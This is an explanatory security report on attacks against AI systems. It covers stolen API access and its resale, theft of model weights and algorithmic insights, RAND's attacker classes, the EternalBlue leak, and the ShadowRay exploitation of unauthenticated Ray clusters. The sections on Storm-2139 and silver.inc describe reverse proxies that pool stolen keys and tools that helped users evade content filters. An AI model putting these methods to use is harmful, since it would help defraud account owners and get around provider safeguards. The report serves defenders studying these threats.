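# How attacks on AI systems spread, from stolen access to stolen model weights

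## Attacks on AI systems and how attack capabilities spread

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to take something of value from the organisation that runs the system or from a customer who pays to use it. These systems run on models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. Those numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. Many leading developers keep their weights on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and a model kept this way is called a closed model. Others publish the weights, and anyone may download and change the resulting open-weight model. Customers of a closed model never handle its weights. Their programs send requests through an interface, called the API, to the developer's serving infrastructure, which is the set of servers,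 software and accounts through which a trained model answers requests.

Breaking into an AI system takes much the same tools and skills as breaking into a bank or a ministry, so who can attack AI depends mostly on how those tools and skills spread. The spread of a capability from the few who first had it to other governments, companies and criminals is usually called diffusion. Its speed can be roughly measured by the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first known use by specialists and its use by less skilled attackers. The length of the lag depends a good deal on which event counts as the first use.

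### What there is to take

Access is the easiest thing to steal. Providers bill the use of a hosted model to an account, so anyone who has the account's password or key can send requests that the owner pays for. LLMjacking is the use of a hosted language model at the victim's expense, through stolen credentials or an unprotected endpoint (a network address where the model receives requests). Criminals can resell the access below the list price and send their own requests under someone else's name. A rival company gains little from stealing access because it can usually buy it. A state can usually buy it too, unless the developer refuses to serve customers there.

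Attackers gain more by getting into the serving infrastructure itself than into one customer's account, because they can then run their own programs on processors that are expensive to rent. They may get in through a software flaw or a supply-chain attack, which reaches the victim through software or a supplier the victim trusts. Criminals can use the processors or rent them out. The processors are much less useful to anyone who wants to train a competitive model, because a theft of hardware time on the scale required would be hard to overlook. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years.

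A model's answers are also valuable in bulk, because training another model on them gives it some of the original's abilities. This is called distillation, and a customer with an ordinary account can do it without breaking into anything. RAND included it in a list of 38 ways to get at a model's weights because the list covered mimicry as well as theft. A few million answers are of little use to a criminal gang that doesn't train models, but a rival developer can use them in place of research and data it would otherwise have to pay for. A government that wants its own industry to catch up benefits indirectly.

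An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 in which better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Many of the ideas behind such gains are small enough to remember. Experts at the report's workshop thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

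Someone who steals an insight gets a way to improve models, not a model itself. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to teach it to give more useful ones. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards. That would be very valuable to a state or company with processors, data and engineers, but a gang without them could at best sell the method on.

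The weights are the finished product in a single file. RAND gave reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are old now, but weights are worth stealing because making a model costs so much more than using one. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model at will. That freedom is probably the main attraction for criminals, provided they have the hardware to run a file that takes up terabytes. Unlike a state, a rival company that steals a model may have to explain to customers and courts where it came from.

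Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are more valuable than any one model's weights, because an insight can also be used in the next generation of models. Stealing weights can provide some of these insights, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. Weights and insights differ most in how hard they are to exfiltrate, or move out of the victim's network. Exfiltration is a serious obstacle to stealing terabytes of weights, but not to stealing an insight that someone can explain in a conversation.

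### How a capability travels

DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021), in *Countering cyber proliferation*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, define offensive cyber capability as the combination of tools, vulnerabilities and skills that goes into attacking computer systems. They count organisational skill along with the technical kind. The breadth of the definition is deliberate, because export controls had treated the problem as one of malicious software crossing borders. The authors split the capability into five "pillars":

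- finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them
- writing malware, the program that does the attacker's work once inside
- command and control, the servers and accounts through which the attacker directs an operation
- operational management, including the choice of targets
- training and support

Each of these can spread without the others. When the paper was written, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses, covered only items in the command and control category.

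The most familiar way attack capabilities spread is through sale. In *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues (2021) sort criminal markets by how hard they are to enter. Markets open to everyone consist mostly of swindlers who prey on would-be criminals, and new techniques rarely appear there. Invitation-only forums have better malware. Zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the maker has issued a fix, are sold only in closed markets, where members vet one another. Buyers pay for them because victims have no patch to install. Kits that exploit older flaws cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars to buy or rent.

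Governments that have money but too few hackers can hire access-as-a-service firms, which sell entry to a target's phone, account or network, often with servers, training and support included. The best known is Israel's NSO Group, which has served operations in 45 countries, according to the primer. In 2020 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, published a list of 129 zero-days found in real attacks since 2014. DeSombre and colleagues counted 72 that had been publicly attributed, 14 of them (about a fifth) to private companies. No single state accounted for as many. The list includes only zero-days that defenders caught, so the fraction is rough, but it indicates that commercial suppliers are comparable to individual states as a source of zero-days.

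The United Arab Emirates went further, hiring contractors to build its surveillance organisation as well as buying tools. In 2008 it set up a surveillance agency on the advice of Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism coordinator. Clarke's consulting firm designed the agency's structure and, until 2010, brought in American subcontractors to build covert networks and train staff. Another American contractor, CyberPoint, followed with Project Raven, in which former US intelligence officers found weaknesses in targets, wrote or acquired malware and helped run operations. Governments can also help this trade grow without buying anything. *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes how they do so through lax company law, diplomatic support for vendors and close ties between vendors and the defence industry,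 among other things.

Attackers don't need to buy vulnerabilities that software companies have already disclosed. When a company releases a fix, it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can still exploit it on any machine without the fix. Most exploits in actual use target known flaws like these, according to a primer by DeSombre and colleagues. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) puts the average time to fix a moderately severe flaw at just over a month for web applications and 150 days for vendors of industrial control systems. The machines' owners then take more time to install the fix.

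Attackers also learn from each other's malware. When a security company publishes its analysis of a government's malware, defenders learn how to detect it and other attackers learn how it works. Smeets's earlier essay, *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, lists reuse of existing malware, practice and the growth of standard toolkits among the processes that lower costs. His examples of reuse are three disk-wiping programs, Groovemonitor (2012), Dark Seoul (2013) and Destover (2014), whose makers seem to have had modest resources and to have achieved more with them each time.

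### EternalBlue

Attack capabilities also spread through leaks. The best documented case is the leak of EternalBlue, in which nearly every step can be dated. EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files across a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made it. According to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), the agency debated whether to tell Microsoft about such a dangerous flaw, kept using it in the meantime, and told the company only in 2017.

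By then the NSA had lost the tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained a collection of NSA exploits and tried to auction it, but found no buyer. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, infers from public events that the NSA had warned Microsoft. The group had shown only screenshots of file names when Microsoft cancelled its February round of updates, and in March Microsoft fixed the flaw the tool exploited.

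Microsoft issued the fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit, EternalBlue, on 14 April. WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that locked up files for ransom, followed on 12 May. It reached 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue to spread, followed on 27 June.

The two attacks came 28 and 74 days after the leak, and the fix came 31 days before it. The diffusion lag was more than five years counted from the NSA's first use, but four weeks counted from publication. Even four weeks overstates the lag, because Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that another tool from the same leak had infected more than 400,000 computers before WannaCry began. The five-year figure measures how long secrecy held, but a defender who has just read about a leak will find the four-week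 figure more useful, because it measures how long others took to build an attack once they had the code.

The exploit WannaCry used went from secret to public in a day, but Microsoft's update still protected anybody who had installed it. WannaCry spread through machines that lacked the update, which Microsoft had issued 59 days before the attack. Some users had neglected to install it, but Check Point Research points out that many were unable to.

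Much of EternalBlue's spread was from one state to others rather than from spies to criminals. DeSombre and colleagues name the Russian, North Korean and Chinese governments among those who reused it. According to some reports, a Chinese hacking group used the exploit from March 2016. If those reports are right, the NSA had lost its monopoly on the exploit about a year before the Shadow Brokers published it.

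### Whether the tools are enough

An attacker needs more than a tool to have a capability. In *No Shortcuts*, Smeets (2022) argues that the barriers to conflict in cyberspace are still too high for many states. More than 40 states had publicly set up a military cyber command by 2022, but he thinks most people badly underestimate what it takes to make one work. He lists five requirements (people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation) and puts people first. They include many who are not hackers, such as linguists, lawyers, analysts who know the target country, and staff who register accounts and buy what the operators need.

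The primer credits Stuxnet, the malware attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, with five zero-day exploits. Smeets writes that it also depended on a Dutch mole who posed as a mechanic and collected intelligence about the centrifuges. Reporters found that the British agency GCHQ worked its way into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages over 2010 and 2011. Tools have to work on the target's actual machines, so a serious attacker needs somewhere to test them. They also stop working when a vendor fixes the flaw, so a programme has to keep producing new ones. A leaked exploit doesn't come with intelligence about the target, a foothold in its network, a place to test or a supply of new tools.

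Smeets also thinks people overstate the importance of zero-days. He quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, who said of large corporate networks that "persistence and focus will get you in". The quote helps his case less than it seems to, because if known flaws and patience are enough, one of his five requirements has become easy to meet and patience is the only barrier left.

DeSombre and colleagues count organisation as one of their pillars, but they disagree with Smeets about the barrier to entry. Their primer describes it as a gradual slope that they expect to get flatter, and the suppliers who sell organisation too support their view. The Emirates could serve as evidence for either side. The country did buy capabilities, but after the advisers of 2008 to 2010 it still needed former American officers to find the flaws and help run the operations. Criminal groups have faced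 fewer difficulties. One member of a gang that broke into company networks allegedly hired a sales manager to sell the access, and by 2020 an automated online market was selling such access.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we consider what the attacker wants. WannaCry needed victims, but it did not matter which. Such an attack can succeed even if most of the world is safe from it, and it does not have to be well made. The Shamoon virus, which Smeets links to Iran, contained at least four significant coding errors and still wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. For these attacks, the spread of tools matters most. Stealing access to an AI system and hijacking its processors are both attacks of this kind, because the attacker can use any careless customer or unpatched server.

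Smeets's view fits the theft of a particular closed model's weights much better. The attacker has a single target, which has reason to be watching, and must learn its network, stay hidden in it and get terabytes out. But Smeets writes mainly about military commands that want to achieve some effect on an enemy, whereas stealing weights is espionage. According to a review of *No Shortcuts* on Lawfare, a national-security site, states are already very well organised for some tasks, including espionage, and may lag instead in working out how to make military use of the new capability. The obstacles that hold back a new cyber command therefore may not stop an established intelligence service.

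Neither view has much bearing on distillation or theft by employees. Distillation requires accounts and engineers but no exploit, and an employee already has the access and local knowledge that an outside team would need months to acquire.

### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND put rough figures on attackers' skill, patience and organisation. Its five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, rank operations by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of model weights, and each is meant to protect against the class with the same number, so SL3 is matched to OC3. The table summarises the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full.

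| Attacker class | One operation is comparable to, at most | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, own attack infrastructure | SL2: can likely stop most of OC2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources and far more access | SL3: can likely stop OC3 |
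| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4: can likely stop most of OC4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years of work, $1 billion, state resources built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of OC5 |

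The classes describe operations, although their titles sound like kinds of people. A capable state can run a low-budget operation when that is enough. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and the promise in the last column is correspondingly weaker.

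OC3 is unusual in grouping criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees. RAND put them together because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. The figures are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including some from government, the security industry and AI companies, and they agreed much more about what the weaker attackers can do than about the stronger ones. RAND acknowledges that the boundaries between categories divide a continuum.

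The 2026 report applies the same numbering to algorithmic insights. A company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, for example, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

RAND did not place EternalBlue on this scale, but its position is not hard to guess. Finding the flaw, building a reliable exploit and keeping both secret for five years was work for an OC4 or OC5 institution. Once the code was published on 14 April 2017, a single competent professional with a few weeks available could use it against unpatched machines, which puts that attack at OC2.

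## Stolen access to AI models and the criminal resale market

LLMjacking takes even less skill than reusing a leaked exploit, because the thief logs in with a working key. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says it first saw the attack in April 2024, and its researchers coined the name. Brucato (2024) described the case that May in *LLMjacking*.

The attackers got in through a web server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The flaw they used had been publicly catalogued in 2021, so the server's owner had had roughly three years to fix it. They copied credentials for the owner's cloud account from the server and used them to try to access Anthropic's language model, Claude, which the cloud provider rents to its customers. None of this required any knowledge of AI. Criminals had long hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which is called cryptojacking,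 and Sysdig based the term "LLMjacking" on that word.

Brucato found a script that the attackers used to test stolen credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The tests were meant to show which credentials worked, how much use each one allowed, and whether the owner kept a record of what users typed. The attackers put no real questions to the models during this testing. The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program. A reverse proxy is a server that receives requests and forwards them to another service. Whoever runs one can pool many stolen accounts behind a single address and give customers access without revealing the credentials.

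Brucato concluded from the tools that the thieves meant to sell access, but he reported no sales or customers. He also mentioned that they may have wanted to collect a model's answers as training data. A proxy would suit that purpose too, because it spreads a large number of requests over many accounts.

Later in 2024, Sysdig found that most requests made with stolen access were for role-playing conversations, and that most were in English, followed by Korean, according to CyberInsider. Many of the attackers were in countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where large technology companies restrict access to their models. These restrictions also create customers for stolen access, who may not care much about a discount because they have no legal price to compare it with.

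### Finders, checkers and sellers

The trade in stolen access involves three jobs, which different people can do: finding keys or unprotected endpoints, checking that they work, and selling the access.

Thieves get access mostly by looking for other people's mistakes. An API key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is a random string of 52 letters and numbers, too long to guess. But programmers sometimes publish code with a key in it, and thieves have written programs that search for these keys, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against a group of resellers. Thieves also take keys from companies they break into, as they did in Sysdig's case. If a company runs a model on its own server and connects that server to the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can use the model without a key.

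Checking matters because many of the credentials that finders bring in are worthless. The owner may already have cancelled the key, or the account may lack permission to use AI models or have a quota too small to resell. The seller then needs a website, a way to take payment and somewhere to advertise, which takes retail skills more than hacking skills.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe all three jobs in a single operation. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. From December 2025 to January 2026 the company ran a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that its owner can watch what they do. Pillar's decoy imitated mistakes that companies commonly make with AI servers, above all leaving them open to the internet with no password. In 40 days it recorded about 35,000 attack sessions. (Cohen and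 Fogel also give an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days better than 40.)

Some visitors tested which models the decoy offered and how good the answers were. Cohen and Fogel traced these tests to machines connected with silver.inc, a website that called itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway". The tests came on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so the group was either using results from public scanning services or running its own scans. Silver.inc offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Its servers were in the Netherlands, at a hosting company that had received thousands of abuse reports.

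The operator used the alias "Hecker", which appeared on the site's administration page. Pillar describes the operation as the first documented and attributed LLMjacking marketplace. But an alias is weak attribution, and Microsoft had published the names of four alleged resellers eleven months earlier.

A honeypot gives good evidence of what attackers look for and how soon they arrive. Anyone who puts an unprotected model server online should expect a stranger to try it within hours. Honeypots give much weaker evidence about victims. A session may be only a single probe, and Pillar built its decoy to be easy to find and use, so its results can't show how often attackers succeed elsewhere, how many real servers are open, or what their owners lose.

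Operation Bizarre Bazaar also accounted for only part of the 35,000 sessions. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other programs. Those attackers seemed to want access to the company networks behind the models. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc, and don't say how much of the remaining traffic came from silver.inc.

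It is also unclear where silver.inc got the access it sold. Unprotected company servers often run open-weight models, in which case a thief gains only processor time. Access to closed models probably came mostly from customers' keys, or from company chatbots that pass questions to a closed model at the company's expense. Pillar's decoy mainly imitated unprotected servers, so it could detect little of the trade in keys.

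CrowdStrike, another security company, included a May 2026 case with a real victim in its annual threat report, which Shivam (2026) summarised for an Indian newspaper in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. The attacker had a long-lasting key to the victim's cloud account, but the account did not at first allow the use of AI models. The attacker gained administrator privileges and, as SiliconANGLE reported, filled in the form on which customers explain what they want the models for. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the provider's rate limit took effect.

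The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, and CrowdStrike believed many came from a reseller's customers. If so, the attacker only had to connect one more account to a service that already had customers. Brucato had called the access form a speed bump two years earlier, and it only slowed this attacker down. The rate limit worked better. Preparing an account can evidently still take skill with cloud systems, even though using it afterwards takes none.

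### Storm-2139

The best source on the people in this trade is a lawsuit by Microsoft. In late July 2024, less than three months after Brucato's report, the company discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that Microsoft's rules forbid. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft sued ten unknown people in a federal court in Virginia. The case record in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) begins on 19 December.

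Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) names four alleged members of a network it calls Storm-2139: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. These are allegations by Microsoft, which is the injured party.

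Microsoft sorts the members into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote a program with a simple form for requesting images, so that people who could not write code could use a stolen key. They also wrote a reverse proxy to carry the requests. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. In its complaint Microsoft calls the proxy "oai reverse proxy", nearly the same name as the open-source program whose traces Brucato had found, so some of the trade's tools seem to have been freely available.

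Users paid for a way around the content rules as well as for access to the model. Microsoft alleges that the tools helped them evade its content filters and that the sellers supplied detailed instructions. Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the unnamed defendants, who seem to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, apparently never made anything that broke the content rules and may only have wanted cheap images.

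Microsoft said in its public statement that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources. But in its complaint, filed the same day, it said it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of the keys.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. In response, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members trying to blame others in the group. One sender claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users and that the people behind it might be stealing millions from Azure. Microsoft published the email without confirming either claim.

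The case's other results are harder to establish. Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions against cybercrime, that this one cut off the group's revenue. It reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other cases on the list, but neither for Storm-2139. Prosecutors may still have acted, since Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals in several countries. A civil judgment from Virginia would be hard to enforce in Iran or Vietnam.

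In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called the suit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end". His doubt was reasonable for the trade as a whole, since Silver.inc was selling access to more than 30 providers a year after the seizure. The suit may well have put Storm-2139 out of business, but a newcomer could use leaked keys and free software to take its place.

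### What stolen access costs and earns

The trade is profitable because the seller pays nothing for the product. Suppose a buyer uses 5 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens in a month. At the prices Brucato gave for Claude 2 in 2024, $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, that use would cost $160. Silver.inc's discounts date from 2026, but the proportions would be the same at any list price.

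| Party | Result for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Owner of the stolen account | Receives a bill for $160 |
| Buyer | Pays $64 to $96 and saves the rest |
| Seller | Takes in $64 to $96 and pays nothing for the model |

The seller has to rent servers and spend time replacing keys that their owners cancel. But these costs barely rise when a customer sends more requests, so an honest reseller who pays the provider for every token can't match the price. Buyers probably expect a large discount, because the service may stop whenever an owner looks at the bill.

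Brucato used the same prices to warn that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day. He took the largest volume that the cloud provider's quota allowed, 500,000 tokens a minute, and supposed that the thief used all of it in four regions around the clock:

500 thousand tokens × $0.016 per thousand × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

That is 2.88 billion tokens a day, or more than two billion words. No single thief has a use for that many, and a reseller would need about 8,600 customers like the one in the table to use them up, more than twice the 3,500 users in the email to Microsoft's lawyers. Brucato called the sum a worst case and reported no actual bill. He also pointed out that a thief who uses up the quota leaves none for the owner.

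Actual bills are hard to find. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote of "large-scale financial" impact in the May 2026 case, but Shivam notes that the company's report gives no final bill. If the provider had answered all 200,000 requests and each had used a thousand tokens at Brucato's prices, the two minutes would have cost $3,200. Later use of the account could have cost far more. Microsoft claimed a loss of at least $5,000 in its complaint and described its costs as "well over" that. But $5,000 is the threshold in the American computer-fraud law, so it gives almost no idea of the real sum.

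### The vendors' growth figures

Most figures for the growth of LLMjacking come from companies that sell protection against it. They are still worth considering, but several measure something narrower or broader than they seem to.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold increase in requests to language models during July 2024. Sysdig says it first noticed the attack only in April, so the starting point may have been very low. The increase also doesn't show that theft grew at the same rate, because a reseller who signs up ten times as many customers can generate ten times the requests without stealing another key.

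Sysdig also reported twice as many internet addresses taking part over the first half of 2024. Its researchers had less than three months of observations for that period, unless they went back through older records. Attackers can also change addresses easily, so the number of attackers may not have doubled. CyberInsider's headline figure for the cost to victims, over $100,000 a day, is roughly double Brucato's. A worst-case estimate like his can double if the thief picks a more expensive model.

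CrowdStrike's numbers, which cover July 2025 to June 2026, are more recent but not much more relevant to stolen model access. Its 171% rise is for criminal activity in cloud systems generally, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, and its 89% figure is for attackers who use AI themselves. CrowdStrike also found that gaining access to models made up 16% of the techniques it observed from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. That share covers a single year, so it can't show growth.

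Another category in the same report is "cost harvesting", in which the attacker deliberately runs up the victim's bill to do damage. CrowdStrike found this to be the most common of the harmful effects it classified. An owner who sees only the bill would struggle to tell sabotage from heavy use by a reseller's customers, so the classification depends a good deal on what investigators know about the attacker's motive.

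The vendors' reports aren't independent of each other. When Sysdig returned to the subject in February 2026, Morin (2026) wrote in *LLMjacking* that new investigations had confirmed the company's early prediction of a commercial market. But the marketplace she describes is silver.inc, and the findings about it are Pillar's. Microsoft's lawsuit is better evidence of a commercial market because Microsoft investigated thefts from its own customers, and the people it accuses can contest its account in court. Microsoft still has its own reasons to portray the thieves as sophisticated. One lawsuit also can't measure growth, and none of these companies gives a count of victims.

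### Why it spread so quickly

The trade in stolen access developed quickly. By late July 2024, about three months after Sysdig first saw the attack, people who could not write code were already using stolen keys through a simple form. The actual delay was probably shorter. The thieves Sysdig watched in April already had a script for ten services and software for sharing accounts, so somebody had been preparing for customers before any researcher noticed.

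LLMjacking used methods from older crimes against cloud accounts, and keys had been turning up in public code for years, so unlike EternalBlue it never depended on a secret. But a stolen account now gave thieves a product they could sell to ordinary people, and they have kept up with that market. Morin notes that they began targeting the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release, and that some learned to switch on models the victim had never used.

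A person who finds a key in published code and uses it fits RAND's lowest class, OC1. The attacker of May 2026 looks more like OC2. Buyers hardly need to be attackers, though Morin goes a little far in concluding that compromising AI infrastructure no longer requires technical skill because "it can simply be bought". A customer behind a reverse proxy gets a model's answers but never sees the key, the victim's network or the model's weights. Her warning applies better to people who buy the keys themselves, who she says may have other plans for the account.

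The defences are ordinary security measures. Cohen and Fogel think requiring a login would stop opportunistic attacks like silver.inc's. Against stolen keys, Morin recommends keys that expire sooner and carry fewer permissions, and she wants both security staff and accountants to review unexpected bills. Each request from a thief resembles one from a paying customer, so staff need to look at the pattern of use. A sudden jump in volume, or requests from a region where the company does no business, are easier to spot.

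Most of this work falls to the many customers of AI companies. Even if a developer guards its own systems well, criminals can sell access to its models at half price using a key stolen from a customer. Customers who run models on their own servers also face the risk that a flaw in the software will let attackers bypass the login.

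## Attacks on the software that runs AI models

A flaw in the software that runs AI models usually affects more than one company, because many companies build their AI systems from the same free software. An attacker who has broken into one company can often use the same method on thousands of others.

### The parts of a serving system

Few companies write all of their serving infrastructure themselves. Most combine ready-made parts, which fall roughly into four layers.

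| Layer | What it does | Example | What an attacker can reach through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Divides work among many machines | Ray | The processors of all those machines, and the files and keys on them |
| Inference server | Loads the weights and computes the answers | NVIDIA Triton, vLLM | The weights, and what users ask |
| Gateway | Passes each request to one of several models and keeps track of costs | LiteLLM | API keys for every model the company uses |
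| Package dependencies | Supply ready-made code to the other layers | Small libraries, often hundreds of them | Whatever the program that installed them can reach |

A company that only rents access to closed models may need just a gateway and its packages, while one that runs a large open-weight model across many machines probably needs all four layers.

Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, gives a good idea of why operators choose the same parts. A very large model doesn't fit in the memory of one machine, and software that spreads it over many is hard to write. Ray is free, does the job reliably and demands little programming skill. Its maker, Anyscale, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that use it. (That doesn't mean outsiders could reach Ray at any of the three.)

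Shared software also helps defenders, because its maker can fix a flaw once for everyone. However, Ray's maker did not agree that Ray needed a fix.

### The disputed flaw in Ray

Ray takes programs from users and divides the work among a cluster, a group of machines that work as one. In 2023 Ray did not check who was sending a program, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run any program on the cluster. Bishop Fox, a security firm, found the flaw in August 2023, according to *CVE-2023-48022*, a summary by Wiz, another security company. The title is the flaw's identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, gives a publication date of 28 November 2023 and a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

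Anyscale, which makes Ray, replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Researchers had reported five flaws, and Anyscale had fixed four. It refused to call the fifth, the missing login, a vulnerability "or even a bug". The company argued that Ray exists to run other people's code, and that anyone who can reach the control page is already supposed to be able to run code. Operators therefore have to keep strangers off the network where Ray runs. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect network security. It promised to add one anyway, as an extra layer of protection.

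The argument is coherent, but it depends on operators reading the manual. Oligo Security found that Ray's control page accepted connections from any network by default, and that many ready-made installation files exposed it to the internet. The industry experts Oligo's researchers talked to had never heard of the function that attackers were abusing. Anyscale had authentication switched on in the paid version that it hosts, according to its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, so the company evidently thought a login was worth having there.

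Because of this disagreement, the catalogue marked the flaw as "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. A security team could scan its systems, install every update and still leave its cluster open to strangers. Oligo sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it has an interest in showing that scanners miss things, but scanners clearly did miss this flaw.

### ShadowRay

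Oligo called both the flaw and the attacks that used it ShadowRay. By March 2024 its researchers had found thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters. The victims worked in fields including education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. Most of the clusters already had a cryptocurrency miner on them or a connection through which attackers could return.

The first mining program that Oligo's researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024, 85 days after the flaw became public. They also give 5 September 2023 as a possible start date for the breach, because an internet address connected with the case had accepted connections on the relevant port since then. This evidence is thin, and Oligo writes only that the breach "might have started" before disclosure. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a catalogue of attack campaigns, and Wiz's summary both give September 2023 without that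 caution. The safest reading is that criminals began exploiting the flaw within 85 days of its disclosure and may have begun before it.

On some clusters, Oligo found records of attackers successfully copying files of scrambled passwords. The researchers also found database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, all within the attackers' reach. Resellers of stolen access look for OpenAI tokens. Oligo warned that attackers could also steal or tamper with models, but it reported no case in which they had.

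The best documented use was cryptocurrency mining. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 participants in a mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds. Oligo estimated that the machines the attackers might have compromised were worth almost $1 billion. It also quoted a rental price of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate is based on the price of buying or renting the hardware, so it is a poor guide to how much the victims lost or the miners earned.

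Anyscale responded to the attacks with a free tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, and it continued to describe the affected clusters as misconfigured. The tool could mainly help operators who already suspected a problem, because those who had never heard of the dispute had little reason to run it.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Attackers were still exploiting the flaw twenty months later. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, which their colleagues at Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. These were new attackers, who first broke in using demonstration code that others had published online. Because Anyscale had issued no fix, the flaw still technically counted as a zero-day. But nobody had to buy it in a closed market, and it never went through a period when only specialists could use it, as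 EternalBlue had.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Elsewhere they write of "over 200,000" servers and a tenfold increase, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. They took the numbers from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and some of the servers were honeypots. They confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Even a tenfold increase would mean that exposed servers multiplied as more people installed Ray, despite two years of warnings.

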